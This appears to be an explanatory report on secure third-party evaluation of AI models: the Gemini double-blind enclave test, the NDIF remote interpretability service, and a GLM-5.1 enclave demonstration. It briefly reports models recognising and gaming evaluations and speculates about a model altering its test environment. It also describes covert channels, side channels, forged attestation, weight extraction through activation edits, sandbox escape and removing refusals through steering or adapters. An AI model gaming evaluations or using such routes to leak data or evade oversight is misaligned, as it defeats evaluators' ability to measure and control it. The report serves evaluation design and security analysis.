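The real assets are thus already in the enclave while the parties are still reading each other's code. In the meantime, PySyft protects the assets by running nothing until both parties approve.

The machine was a virtual computer on Google Cloud with one 80-gigabyte H100 and a processor with Intel's enclave technology, TDX. It ran inside Confidential Space, a Google service that combines an enclave with a stripped-down operating system. Google streamed the model's weights in at start-up. AVERI held the keys to the prompts and the model's replies.

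### Approving code that nobody can read

In step 6, each party has to approve code that the other wants to hide. Google wants to keep its inference code secret, and an evaluator's scoring code may reveal what the test is looking for. But neither side can safely trust its secrets to a program it cannot read.

The proposed solution relies on large programs being made of small operations. How Google combines thousands of matrix multiplications may be a secret, but matrix multiplication is in textbooks and free libraries such as PyTorch. If the software can guarantee that a hidden passage uses only approved operations, none of which can send data over a network or write it somewhere from which it might escape, the evaluator does not need to know how the passage combines them. OpenMined's syft-restrict tool checks this when a party submits the code. A reviewer might see a function with its contents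 blacked out and a signed note that it only multiplies, adds and reshapes tables of numbers. The tool can also hide the evaluator's scoring code from the developer.

This is a clever way to establish where data can go, but it doesn't establish what the program computes, because the approved operations can be used to build any network. The edit problem therefore remains, since a more cautious model than the one Google sells could have passed the same check. *Double Blind Evals* describes measurements of the software layers but no check that the weights streamed into the enclave were the ones customers use. AVERI could have made a rough check by sending harmless prompts to the enclave and the public service and comparing the replies, but the technical report mentions no such comparison.

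### Where the test fell short of the design

Google did not get Gemini's code into the form that the allowlist requires, because running the model only with layers from open-source libraries would have taken too much engineering for the project. Some proprietary code therefore stayed in the enclave, and AVERI could neither inspect it nor limit it to approved operations. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it. *Double Blind Evals* does not say how much code this was. The redaction scheme was the main new idea in the design, but it was too demanding for even a small commercial model, at least within this project's budget.

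The builds were also not fully reproducible. Google publishes the source code and expected measurements of Confidential Space's operating system, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so nobody else can compile the source and get the same file. AVERI could check that the enclave ran the version whose measurements Google had published, but could not independently confirm that this version came from the published source.

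Google's multiple roles in the test created a larger difficulty. The design has each participant verify the attestation itself, without a central service, but in the test Google's services signed and verified the report. Google also owned the model and ran the cloud, and an enclave is meant to keep the cloud operator out.

Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* leaves attacks on Google Cloud itself out of its scope. Google's infrastructure includes the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine among several customers), the virtual security chip that stores the measurements, the firmware that starts the enclave, and the attestation service. The exclusion is reasonable for the intended customers, such as banks that want to search their combined records for fraud without showing them to one another, because Google is neutral between them. Google was not neutral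 between AVERI and Google DeepMind, which is part of the same company.

An alternative to Google's own attestation service already existed. *Confidential Space Security Assessment* (Pey, Gazdag and Costa, 2025), a review by the security firm NCC Group for Google, found no major vulnerabilities, only some minor weaknesses in how the system was hardened. The review tested Confidential Space with Intel's attestation service as well as Google's. It concluded that customers need not place implicit trust in Google when Intel checks the reports and a different cloud company, Amazon, stores the confidential data. Someone who corrupted Intel's service would still need an accomplice at Google. In the Gemini test, Google's own service checked the reports, so an attacker would not have needed anyone at Intel. The 2024 rehearsal was better on this point because Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the reports,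 and neither was a party to the evaluation.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The arrangement made it very unlikely that the prompts would accidentally end up in a log file, in front of a curious employee or in a training set, and these accidents are a large part of the contamination problem. To steal the prompts, Google would have had to tamper with its own cloud or plant something in the uninspected code, and probably involve several people. Nothing suggests that it did. But AVERI's protection against theft rested partly on Google's good faith, as it would have under a contract.

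### What came out

In the framework's diagram, the evaluator receives aggregate metrics, such as the share of replies that broke the rules. In the test, AVERI received the replies themselves, decrypted them and had its staff evaluate them. This makes sense, because deciding whether a reply helps someone build a weapon can require a human reader, and an automatic grader would have needed the same protection as the model. As a result, far more data left the enclave than the diagram shows. A thousand replies of 2,000 characters each come to about 16 million bits, while a single count of violations takes roughly 10 bits.

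Google gave up little by letting AVERI see the replies, because any customer can collect as many from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and learn about as much about the weights. Hiding the replies from Google mattered more, since refusals often repeat the request and would have revealed the prompts.

Neither test of Gemini led to a published score. *Double Blind Evals* contains no findings about how the model behaved on AVERI's prompts or Singapore's. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative remarks and some small-scale numbers. The public has learned only that the procedure can run. Even a published score would have needed careful interpretation. MLCommons warns that doing well on AILuminate means only that the benchmark has not found critical weaknesses, and that results vary considerably with the choice of prompts.

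The accounts of the test come from its participants. *Double Blind Evals* has 30 authors, half of whom give Google as an affiliation, and the others come from AVERI, OpenMined, MLCommons and the Singapore institute. AVERI took no payment for the work, according to MINT Research, and refuses cash from leading AI companies, but it accepts credits for using their models, including from Google DeepMind. Most of the shortcomings above come from the participants' own report. They do not describe any attempt by an outsider to extract the prompts or the weights from this set-up.

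### Side channels

An operator who cannot read an enclave's memory may still learn something by watching how the enclave uses it. Such indirect signals are called side channels, and *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit for measuring them on AMD's enclaves.

One method uses memory pages, the blocks of about 4,000 bytes in which a computer manages its memory. The hypervisor blocks access to a page, so the enclave has to stop when it needs that page. The hypervisor then records the page, unblocks it and lets the enclave continue. After many repetitions, the operator has an ordered list of the pages the enclave used. If a program looks up each word of a prompt in a large table, the list may reveal the words. Another method uses the cache, a small, fast memory that programs on the same processor share. The attacker fills part of it with its own data, lets the enclave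 run, and then measures how long that data takes to load. Slow loading means the enclave pushed the data out, which reveals the enclave's memory use in blocks of 64 bytes.

AMD's enclaves can also leak information because the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted text. An operator that can read the encrypted memory can therefore tell when a value returns to an earlier one. Intel's TDX prevents the hypervisor from reading the encrypted memory, and AMD plans a similar protection for its newer processors. Neither company has closed the page and cache channels. Intel, AMD and the chip designer Arm all exclude these channels from the protections they promise, leaving application developers to write programs that do not leak through them.

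In the experiment most relevant to the Gemini test, Zhang and colleagues had a program deliberately leak data from an enclave by signalling to a cooperating hypervisor through its memory use. The data escaped at 497 kilobits per second or more. At that speed, 1,000 prompts of 600 characters each, or about 4.8 million bits, would leak in around ten seconds. The experiment used a small program on an AMD processor, whereas Gemini ran mostly on a GPU next to an Intel processor. Zhang and colleagues expect many of their attacks to work on other makers' chips with few changes, but they did not test a language model.

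A leak of this kind needs code inside the enclave and control of the hypervisor outside it. Google ran the hypervisor and supplied code that AVERI could not inspect. A complete allowlist would have made such a leak harder to build but would not have ruled it out, because the allowlist stops a program from sending data over the network, which a covert channel does not use. Hidden code could signal a one with a large multiplication and a zero with a small multiplication, both of which are permitted operations.

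### Physical attacks and the operator's position

Someone with access to the hardware can go further and forge attestation reports. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They put a cheap home-made device between a server's processor and its memory modules and recorded the encrypted traffic. Because identical data at one address always encrypts in the same way, they could recover the keys that Intel machines use to sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can produce a valid report for an unprotected machine, and the researchers showed that this also undermines the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind.

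This answer is tolerable for most cloud customers, because an outsider would have to get into a guarded data centre and open the right server, and the cloud company has a reputation to lose and little interest in any one customer's data. These reasons are weaker when the operator is also the other party to the test. Google controlled the servers and the hypervisor, and it had an interest in how its model scored.

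These attacks put only the prompts at risk, though. Google's weights were on its own machines, and AVERI controlled neither the hardware nor the hypervisor. A neutral host would protect AVERI better, but Google would then have to put its weights, which are worth far more than a set of prompts, on another company's computers, where side channels and physical access would threaten them. This may explain why a developer would agree to an enclave on its own cloud first. The remaining risk is probably acceptable for AILuminate's reserve prompts, since MLCommons can write new ones. A government with classified questions about weapons would have more reason to insist on another host, or at least on an attestation service that the developer does not run.

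### Tests the enclave allowed and tests it blocked

The Gemini runs show that an evaluator can put secret questions to a private model and read the answers. This is black-box testing, but it protects the questions better than an ordinary interface does. That protection matters more with repeated testing, because AVERI can reuse secret prompts to measure several model generations on the same scale. Prompts it sends through the public interface may be useless for Google's next model.

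Nobody in either test looked inside a private model. *Double Blind Evals* lists activation probing, steering of a model's internal representations and analysis of the probabilities behind each word among the reasons evaluators want weights, but the Gemini runs included none of these. They also involved no fine-tuning and no gradients, which show how each weight affects an answer. An enclave could in principle allow such work, because the parties can approve any code they like. But Google would have to approve outputs that reveal much more about the weights, and the evaluator's code would have to refer to particular layers, which was how GPT-2's architecture became visible in 2024. *Double Blind Evals* leaves the software that would mask a model's architecture to future work.

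The procedure also suits fixed sets of prompts better than open-ended probing. Evaluators who test a model's resistance to misuse usually change their approach after each reply. Tests of cyber skills let a model use tools and attack practice computers, which would all need to fit inside the sealed environment. Isaac and colleagues name cybersecurity as a field where secrecy is particularly important. *Double Blind Evals* speculates that an enclave might help to contain a capable model, because if the model altered its own test environment, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. However, the measurements it describes are taken as software loads, so they might not detect a change to a program that is already running.

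Model size was another limit. The H100's 80 gigabytes can hold at most 40 billion weights at 16 bits each, and that leaves no room for the computation. A model with a trillion weights would need 2,000 gigabytes, or at least 25 H100s. Google and its partners plan to try encrypted clusters of GPUs. This brings new risks because the GPUs have to exchange data constantly, and Trask and colleagues warned in 2024 that the timing of this traffic could reveal proprietary details about the model.

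Computing speed was not much of an obstacle for ordinary prompts. *Double Blind Evals* puts the slowdown at under 5 per cent, but that figure comes from NVIDIA's 2023 measurements, not from the Gemini runs. A separate demonstration on the open model GLM-5.1 measured how much interpretability tools slow a model down. The main burdens were legal agreements and code review, as in 2024. The participants have not published how many weeks or staff hours the Gemini test took. Such figures would be useful soon, because a law in Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028, according to MINT Research. An auditor with several clients could not easily negotiate agreements like these for each new model.

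## Remote experiments on open models: the National Deep Inference Fabric

Researchers who want to look inside a model mostly use open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. They don't need anyone's permission, but they need enough hardware to run the model. A model with 405 billion weights at 16 bits each takes 810 gigabytes, about ten times what the graphics chip in the Gemini test could hold.

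The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a free research service that hosts large open-weight models on shared machines and lets researchers experiment on the models' internals over the internet. The US National Science Foundation funds it, and a team at Northeastern University in Boston, directed by the computer scientist David Bau, develops it. The service runs on Delta, a computing cluster at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF. Researchers use it through NNsight, a free Python library that the same team wrote.

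The team had noticed that the models used in research on model internals were falling behind new models in size. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, examined 184 papers on the internals of open-weight language models. The median newly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in these papers in 2019 and 2020, and 10.3 times as large by 2024. The papers all came from the citations of one survey, so the exact ratios may be off, but a large gap is to be expected when most university groups can afford only a few GPUs.

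### Hardware, models and users

In June 2026 the service had one machine with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs and six machines with four older A40 GPUs each, according to NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*. NDIF labelled the versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights "hot", which presumably means they were already in GPU memory. It labelled the 405-billion version and DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights, "warm", which presumably means the service had to load them first. The eight H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for the largest Llama but not for both warm models at once.

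NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. Researchers can ask the service to load other open models, including checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training.

Sources differ on who may use NDIF. NDIF's *Get Started* describes the models as open for public use and asks only that researchers register for a free key. NDIF's *The Fabric* limits the publicly funded computers to education and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator, who sign in through the academic login service CILogin. *Remote Execution*, the guide for lmprobe, a separate tool that can run on NDIF, says access is for US-based users only. Researchers elsewhere can still use the NNsight library on their own machines.

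NDIF's public figures measure interest better than use. It reports more than 1,200 members in its online chat group and more than 110 published papers, but the papers include work with the NNsight library as well as with NDIF. The total may therefore include studies of small models run on a laptop alongside experiments on the 405-billion-parameter Llama.

### One experiment, from laptop to result

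Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrate the system with two unfinished sentences, one about the Colosseum and one about the Louvre, that both end with "in the city of". Llama 3.1 8B normally completes the Louvre sentence with "Paris". Using a technique called activation patching, they copy one activation vector from the Colosseum sentence into the Louvre sentence partway through the computation to see whether the answer changes.

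The researcher writes the experiment on her laptop. NNsight first loads a meta model, which has the names and shapes of the real model's parts but none of its weights. She then opens a block of code, gives it the two sentences and sets an option that sends the work to NDIF. Inside the block she refers to the output of layer 5 as if it already existed.

At this point nothing has run. In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, NNsight gives the researcher a placeholder and records what she does to it. Reading the Colosseum vector is one step, and writing it over the Louvre vector is another. She uses a command called save to mark the model's final output as something she wants back. NNsight links these steps into an intervention graph, which specifies the operations, their order, and where in the model each one happens. It can also test the graph on dummy arrays that have the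 right shapes but no contents, which catches many mistakes before the experiment uses any GPU time.

When the block ends, NNsight converts the graph into JSON, a plain-text data format, and sends it to NDIF's server. The server puts the request in a queue and passes it to the copy of Llama that is already running. The connection between the graph and the model is a hook, a function that PyTorch (the software library underneath) calls whenever a chosen part of the model finishes its work. A hook can read that part's output or replace it. Here the hook at layer 5 makes one replacement,

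h_Louvre ← h_Colosseum,

where h is the layer's activation vector for the last token of each landmark's name. The remaining layers carry on as usual with the altered numbers, and the model completes the Louvre sentence with "Rome". This suggests that, by an early layer, that vector already carries what the model needs to choose a city.

NDIF then removes the hooks, returns what the researcher saved and discards everything else. In this example, she gets back a score for every token in Llama's vocabulary at every position in both sentences, around three million numbers. She could instead have had the server return only the highest-scoring token.

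Larger models need one more step, because several GPUs each hold a slice of every layer's output. NDIF gathers the slices into one array, applies the researcher's operations and splits the array again. It does this automatically, so a researcher can test her code locally on a small model and then run it on a model fifty times the size.

Experiments that need many runs can stay entirely on the server. For instance, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from activations, and download only the finished probe. She can also train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed.

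### From a graph to Python code

The graph also had a security purpose. Garçon, an internal tool at Anthropic, lets researchers attach any code to a hosted model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that this makes it unsafe for several people to share one running copy, so each Garçon user needs a separate copy, which is expensive. With a graph, the server performs only operations on an approved list, so a researcher cannot make it open a network connection unless somebody has added that function. The protection comes from the list, because a JSON file can name a dangerous function as easily as a harmless one.

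NNsight no longer works quite like this. According to its guide, the library now extracts the source code of the researcher's block before any of it runs, compiles it, and executes it in a separate thread alongside the model. NDIF's technical documentation from January 2026 covers a "Python module whitelist" under remote execution, which would make little sense if the server accepted only graphs. Requests therefore almost certainly travel as Python code now, and the server limits which modules that code can import.

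This lets researchers write ordinary loops and conditions where the graph version needed special commands, but it makes the server harder to defend. For example, the whitelist may permit a numerical library but not the module that reads files. If the library has loaded that module for its own use, code that can reach inside the library may find the module there without importing anything. A good sandbox, meaning a restricted environment for running untrusted code, blocks this, but its designers have to anticipate every such route.

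NDIF's case for letting researchers share a model rested on their submitting graphs rather than arbitrary code. For Python requests, it rests on the whitelist and any other safeguards around the code. NDIF's *National Deep Inference Fabric* (2023), the guide to its open-source server, shows that the server also runs in containers. A container separates a program from most of the rest of the machine. This should limit the damage from an escape, but it does not separate a researcher's code from a model running in the same container.

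### What the controls protect, and from whom

NDIF's controls protect the host's computers from its users, and the users from one another. They don't need to keep the models' weights secret, because anyone can already download them.

Registration and keys let NDIF identify who sent a request and cut off someone who misbehaves. NDIF isolates users from one another in two documented ways. It attaches a researcher's changes only for the length of her run, so the next person gets the original model. It also gives users a copy of the parameters, so someone who overwrites a layer's weights cannot damage the shared version. The copy does not stop users from reading the parameters, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues list access to parameters, activations and gradients among NNsight's features.

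The National Deep Inference Fabric, as its team describes it, runs requests for the same model one after another. The team planned to combine several users' prompts into a single run later, which would use the GPUs better. Running requests in sequence is safer because, with combined prompts, the server would have to track which rows of each array belonged to which user, and a mistake could let one researcher see or change another's data.

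Some developers, including Meta, make users accept a licence before they can download a model from Hugging Face, the website that distributes most open models. NDIF relies on the same check. NNsight has to fetch the model's structure, without its weights, from Hugging Face before it can send a request, and Hugging Face refuses anyone the developer has not approved. As Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe it, this check happens on the user's side. Someone who got the structure from a friend, or wrote their own program to contact the server, might get around it unless the server checks again. The consequences would be small, since anyone prepared to do that could probably find a copy of the weights too.

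Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues mention no limits on time, memory or the size of results. A free service with 32 GPUs surely has some, because one researcher who saved every activation from a long text could otherwise fill the shared memory. But this is an inference from how such services usually work.

NDIF also has no technical safeguard that hides researchers' prompts and experiments from its operators. The server needs both in readable form to run them, and there is no enclave to shield them. This matters little for harmless prompts, such as sentences about the Louvre, but an evaluator with secret questions about weapons would have to trust the operators or install the open-source server on her own machines.

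A researcher using the fabric has less reason to worry that the operator will swap the model for another. The weights are public, so a group with enough hardware can repeat an experiment and compare the results.

### Speed

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed NNsight on a machine with four NVIDIA H100 GPUs, where the researcher has to load the model, and on NDIF, where it is already loaded. The task was activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences, using models from OPT, an older open family from Meta.

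| Model | Loading, own machine | Setup, NDIF | Patching, own machine | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 1.9 s | 0.4 s | 0.12 s | 0.49 s |
| OPT 66B | 23.7 s | 0.4 s | 1.9 s | 2.7 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 s | 0.5 s | 0.33 s | 1.0 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 s | 0.7 s | 2.0 s | 2.4 s |

They conclude that remote execution is faster for models with 3 billion weights or more, but this is true only if the time to load the model counts. The patching itself took longer on NDIF at every size they tested, because the request and the results travel over a network. With Llama 3.1 70B, a researcher using her own machine starts about 43 seconds behind but gains nearly 0.4 seconds per batch, so she is ahead after about 114 batches. Many studies need far more batches than that, so speed is a weak reason to use NDIF for a group that already owns four H100s. NDIF matters much more to the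 many groups without that hardware.

Petals, an earlier system, is a more useful comparison for judging NDIF's design. It spreads a model across volunteers' computers but runs the researcher's own operations on her machine. To patch a layer, she has to download the activations, change them and send them back. The two systems were about equally fast at ordinary text prediction, but NDIF was significantly faster at patching because the activations stayed on the server.

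Users wait longer when many people share the same model. The team simulated between 1 and 100 simultaneous users of Llama 3.1 8B on a single GPU, each asking for the output of one randomly chosen layer. The median waiting time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, as expected when each request waits for the ones ahead of it, and the waits also became less predictable. The requests were tiny, with prompts of at most 24 words, so a queue of people training probes on a much larger model would move far more slowly.

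### The research it supports and what it rules out

The published work is mainly about interpretability, the study of how models compute their answers. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite a study in which Arnab Sen Sharma, a member of the team, and others used NNsight to investigate how Mamba recalls facts. Mamba has a different design from the transformers behind most chatbots, so a tool built only for transformers would not have worked on it. NNsight can also run attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of many patches at once, and sparse dictionary learning, which breaks activations down into a larger number of simpler features.

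These experiments all need white-box access, which the LinkedIn and Gemini pilots did not provide. Nobody at NDIF has to approve an experiment before it runs, so a researcher can look at a result and test a new idea a minute later, whereas at Dailymotion each follow-up question required another review.

NDIF's main limit is its selection of models. It cannot offer closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, a restriction that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call a key limitation. Its largest models date from 2024 and January 2025. Researchers can request others, but NDIF can add an open model only when it has enough free memory to run it.

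NDIF is also poorly suited to long training runs. Training a small adapter on the server works, but retraining all the weights of a large model takes several times the memory needed to run it and would occupy GPUs that other people are waiting for. A whitelist of Python modules probably also rules out custom kernels (programs that a researcher writes to run directly on the GPU), since these usually come with their own compiled code. NNsight can run part of an experiment on the researcher's own machine, which may avoid this restriction, but the activations then have to travel back and forth between that machine and the server, as they do in Petals.

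### Serving a closed model this way

*Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, July 2024) presents the service as a pilot for a larger system. Bau cites Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developer published the weights. People used it to make child sexual abuse images, and the developer could not recall the copies. He proposes structured access that extends to a model's internals, so that the owner could still update the model or shut it off. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also consider it technically feasible for companies to offer their closed models through such a system.

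NDIF cannot test whether its design would keep a private model's parameters secret, because its models are already public. A company adopting the design would have to stop researchers from reading the parameters directly, which is easy but would not be enough. Many parts of a language model multiply an input vector x by a matrix of weights W, giving y = Wx. NNsight lets a researcher overwrite x and read y. If she sets the first entry of x to 1 and the rest to 0, then y is the first column of W, and she can get the other columns in the same way. The model does this multiplication separately for each token, so she can recover the whole matrix in a single run by using a text with as many tokens as W has columns.

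Allowing only small changes to real activations would not stop a researcher from recovering the weight matrix W. If she adds a small vector d to the activation x and compares the result with an unaltered run, the difference is W(x + d) − Wx = Wd, which gives her a column of W when d has a single non-zero entry. This is a simple case of the problem that Casper and colleagues described. Restricting the operations she can run cannot solve it without removing much of what makes the access useful, so the company has to restrict what leaves the server.

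Bau proposes to do this with a bandwidth limit and contracts that forbid extracting the weights. The limit should be low enough that stealing the model would take all users' combined bandwidth for months or years. If stealing a trillion-weight model of about 2,000 gigabytes is to take a year, all users together can download at most about 5.5 gigabytes a day. A researcher who wanted raw activation vectors of 6,144 numbers for 10 million tokens would need about 123 gigabytes, which would use everyone's allowance for more than three weeks.

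She would have to change how she works. If she trained her probe on the server, she could download about 12 kilobytes. Bau expects that researchers could do all their legitimate work with downloads this small, and NDIF shows that the software can support it. Researchers currently face no such limit, so it is unclear whether they would accept one, especially since people who explore data often want to keep it and return to it later.

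Using NNsight on a closed model would also reveal the model's architecture, because NNsight shows the researcher a skeleton with the name and shape of each part. GPT-2's architecture became visible for a similar reason in the 2024 enclave test. NNsight is a natural starting point for the masking software that Trask and colleagues proposed after that test, because it already separates describing an experiment from running it. The company could supply an invented skeleton, let the researcher ask for "a layer about halfway through" and translate her request on the server. But the length of a saved activation vector would still reveal the layer's width, so the server would have to return only finished results, such as a probe's accuracy. Particular components, such as the attention heads that move information between tokens, would be difficult to study without seeing the architecture.

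A sandbox escape would also be much more serious on a closed model's server than at NDIF, where an intruder might disrupt other people's work or misuse some GPUs. On the closed model's server, the researcher's code would run next to weights that the company could never recover once stolen, and an escape might let her copy them out by a route that the bandwidth limit does not cover.

Bandwidth limits also don't prevent users from misusing a model without copying it. A user who can change activations or train an adapter can try to remove a model's refusals, then collect harmful answers as ordinary text. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that transparency may help people exploit models. NDIF adds little to this risk beyond free computing because its models are already open, but a company that offered the same access to a closed model would in effect be giving each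 researcher a model without safeguards. It would need to vet users and monitor what they generated, and it would probably have to give up the open registration that makes NDIF convenient.

Someone would also have to run the server. Bau imagines a network of providers, starting with the National Science Foundation's service and including neutral third parties that don't compete with the model's developer or its users. Few developers are likely to trust a neutral host with their weights. They could run the open-source server themselves, but they would then see every experiment, as LinkedIn and Dailymotion did.

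## Reading activations inside an enclave: the GLM-5.1 demonstration

The Gemini test protected a private model but gave AVERI only its replies, while NDIF gives researchers access to the internals of models that are already public. In 2026 Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank in Brussels, tried to combine this protection with access to internals by putting a very large model in an enclave and reading its activations there.

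In an earlier policy brief on the European Union's AI rules, the think tank Pour Demain called black-box testing insufficient and recommended de facto white-box access as well, according to OpenMined's *Model Access for Evaluations*. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) still doubted that enclaves could handle models with billions of weights. The following year, Alejandro Tlaie and Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the demonstration in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, published on the website of Tinfoil, the company whose enclaves Pour Demain used.

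A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. An evaluator can try to suppress this recognition by steering, or adding a chosen vector to the activations, and see whether the behaviour changes. Small models may be poor substitutes for large ones in this work. *vLLM-Lens*, an announcement of the interpretability tool that Pour Demain used, cites research that found evaluation gaming in GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.1, and evaluation awareness in the trillion-weight Kimi K2.5, but did not find the same phenomenon in smaller models.

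### The proposed interface

In Pour Demain's design, the developer puts the weights and the software that runs them into the enclave, and the evaluator puts in a dataset and the code for the test. The evaluator's code can access the model's internals only through four operations.

Activation capture copies the numbers that a chosen layer computes. Steering changes those numbers while the model runs. Input gradients measure how much the output would change if each part of the prompt changed slightly, which helps show which words an answer depended on.

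The fourth operation, expert-routing analysis, applies to models that use only some of their weights at a time. GLM-5 has 744 billion weights but uses only 40 billion at a time, according to Neurohive's *GLM-5*. The model divides many of its layers into groups of weights called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few experts for each token. GLM-5.1 appears to share this architecture. An evaluator could check whether the router picks different experts for questions about weapons than for harmless chemistry questions.

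None of the four operations returns the weights directly, but some can reveal them indirectly. An evaluator who can both steer and capture can use the trick from the previous section, where a small change to a layer's input reveals a column of its weight matrix. Gradients can also reveal weights. If one part of a model computes y = w · x, where w is a list of weights and x is the input, then the gradient of y with respect to x is w itself. A gradient taken through a whole model reveals less because it mixes the weights of many layers. Still, the interface alone cannot keep the weights secret, so the design also needs an egress stage that restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave.

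*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes much the same combination under the name "de facto glass-box" evaluation. It adds a formal threat model and three ways of deploying the system that distribute trust differently, so that more developers might agree to take part. It describes the underlying enclave technology as ready for production, but the interface as a design that still has to be built and tested.

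### A bound on what leaks

The simplest bound on what an evaluator could extract through the egress stage comes from information theory. Let W be the weights and O₁ to Oₙ the outputs that leave the enclave. If the egress stage holds the first output to b₁ bits, the second to b₂ bits and so on, then

I(W; O₁, …, Oₙ) ≤ b₁ + … + bₙ,

where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits that the outputs reveal about the weights. The bound holds however cleverly the evaluator writes her code and however she adapts each request to the last result.

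Suppose a developer allows one megabyte of output per evaluation. The weights of GLM-5.1 take up about 744 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so a thief would need at least 744,000 evaluations to copy them exactly. One megabyte is enough for many legitimate tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has used the same tool to run three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations. One 16-bit score per conversation from each probe would take up about 2 kilobytes. If each conversation had 200 tokens, the raw activations of a single layer would take up about 900 megabytes. Routing records are much smaller than activations. If a router picks 8 of 256 experts, its choice takes about 49 bits per token, roughly a two-thousandth of the size of an activation vector with 6,144 numbers.

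The bound holds only if the egress stage counts all the information that leaves, including error messages and the time each reply takes. The covert channel that Zhang and colleagues built could carry a megabyte out in about 16 seconds without passing through that stage. The developer also has to apply the limit to all evaluators together, since otherwise several of them could pool their allowances.

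The bound also applies to an exact copy of the weights, and a thief might accept an approximate one. Rounding the weights to 4 bits would halve the number of evaluations needed, and a cruder imitation would take even fewer. A one-megabyte limit does not protect the model's architecture, which can be described in a few hundred bytes. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the size of the weights or of the serving code can be highly sensitive.

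### Running GLM-5.1

Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1 with vLLM, a widely used free program for serving language models, and vllm-lens, a plugin from UK AISI. The plugin attaches hooks to the model, as NNsight does, but supports fewer kinds of experiment because it reads and alters only the residual stream, the running vector that each layer takes in and adds to.

This narrowness may help with security. NDIF has to defend its server against researchers' Python code. According to its package page, *vLLM-lens*, the plugin takes ordinary prompts with extra settings, such as which layers to record or which vector to add, and researchers who want another kind of hook have to edit its source. A developer could review the plugin once and then accept requests that contain no code. The evaluator's scoring program would still need review or a sandbox if it ran in the enclave.

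By default, vllm-lens returns captured activations to whoever requested them, so Pour Demain had to add its own restrictions. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the demonstration included the access controls and governance layer from Pour Demain's white paper. They give timings for the plugin but not for expert-routing analysis or input gradients, which the published version of vllm-lens does not support. Adding gradients would take substantial work because vLLM is built to run models and normally discards the intermediate results needed to calculate them.

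GLM-5.1 ran across eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, the same number as in NDIF's largest machine. At 16 bits per weight, the model would take nearly 1,500 gigabytes, more than the eight GPUs can hold, so Pour Demain almost certainly used a version rounded to about 8 bits. That version is still far larger than any model that could have fit on the single GPU used in the Gemini test. The demonstration did not use an encrypted cluster of many machines, which *Double Blind Evals* calls the next milestone.

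### The cost in time

McCann-Sayles and Verma put the enclave's overhead at 33 to 38 per cent. Their breakdown appears to cover two models. They give times in seconds for a model they do not name, and only percentages for GLM-5.1.

| Configuration | Enclave protection off | Enclave protection on | Added by protection | Added for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vLLM | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
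| vLLM in eager mode, no plugin | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | not given |
| vLLM with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The rows differ because of how the machine's main processor, the CPU, sends instructions to the GPU, which does the arithmetic. A single token takes hundreds of instructions. vLLM normally saves time with a feature called CUDA Graphs, which records the whole sequence once so that the CPU can replay it with one instruction per token.

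Hooks do not work with a recording because they are written in Python, and the GPU replays a recording without calling any Python. vllm-lens therefore turns recording off and uses eager mode, in which the CPU sends each instruction separately.

The enclave makes eager mode slower. Calculation inside the GPU runs at full speed, but the CPU and GPU have to encrypt what they send each other, because the operator could tap the connection between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a token takes 300 instructions and encryption adds 10 microseconds to each. This adds 3 milliseconds per token in eager mode and 0.01 milliseconds with a recording. In the measurements, protection added about 0.05 seconds to ordinary vLLM and 0.6 seconds to vLLM with the plugin.

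The middle row of the table shows that eager mode causes nearly all of this. The plugin accounts for a few percentage points at most. With protection off, the run with the plugin was slightly faster than the run without it, so the measurements must contain some noise.

The 33 to 38 per cent slowdown comes from adding an enclave to a setup that is already slow. Compared with ordinary vLLM on an unprotected machine, vllm-lens in an enclave took about 4.9 times as long (2.168 seconds against 0.445). About two thirds of the extra time comes from eager mode and would occur without any enclave. An interpretability researcher who already uses vllm-lens would notice only the 33 to 38 per cent slowdown, but a developer deciding how many GPUs to set aside for an evaluator should consider the full 4.9-fold difference.

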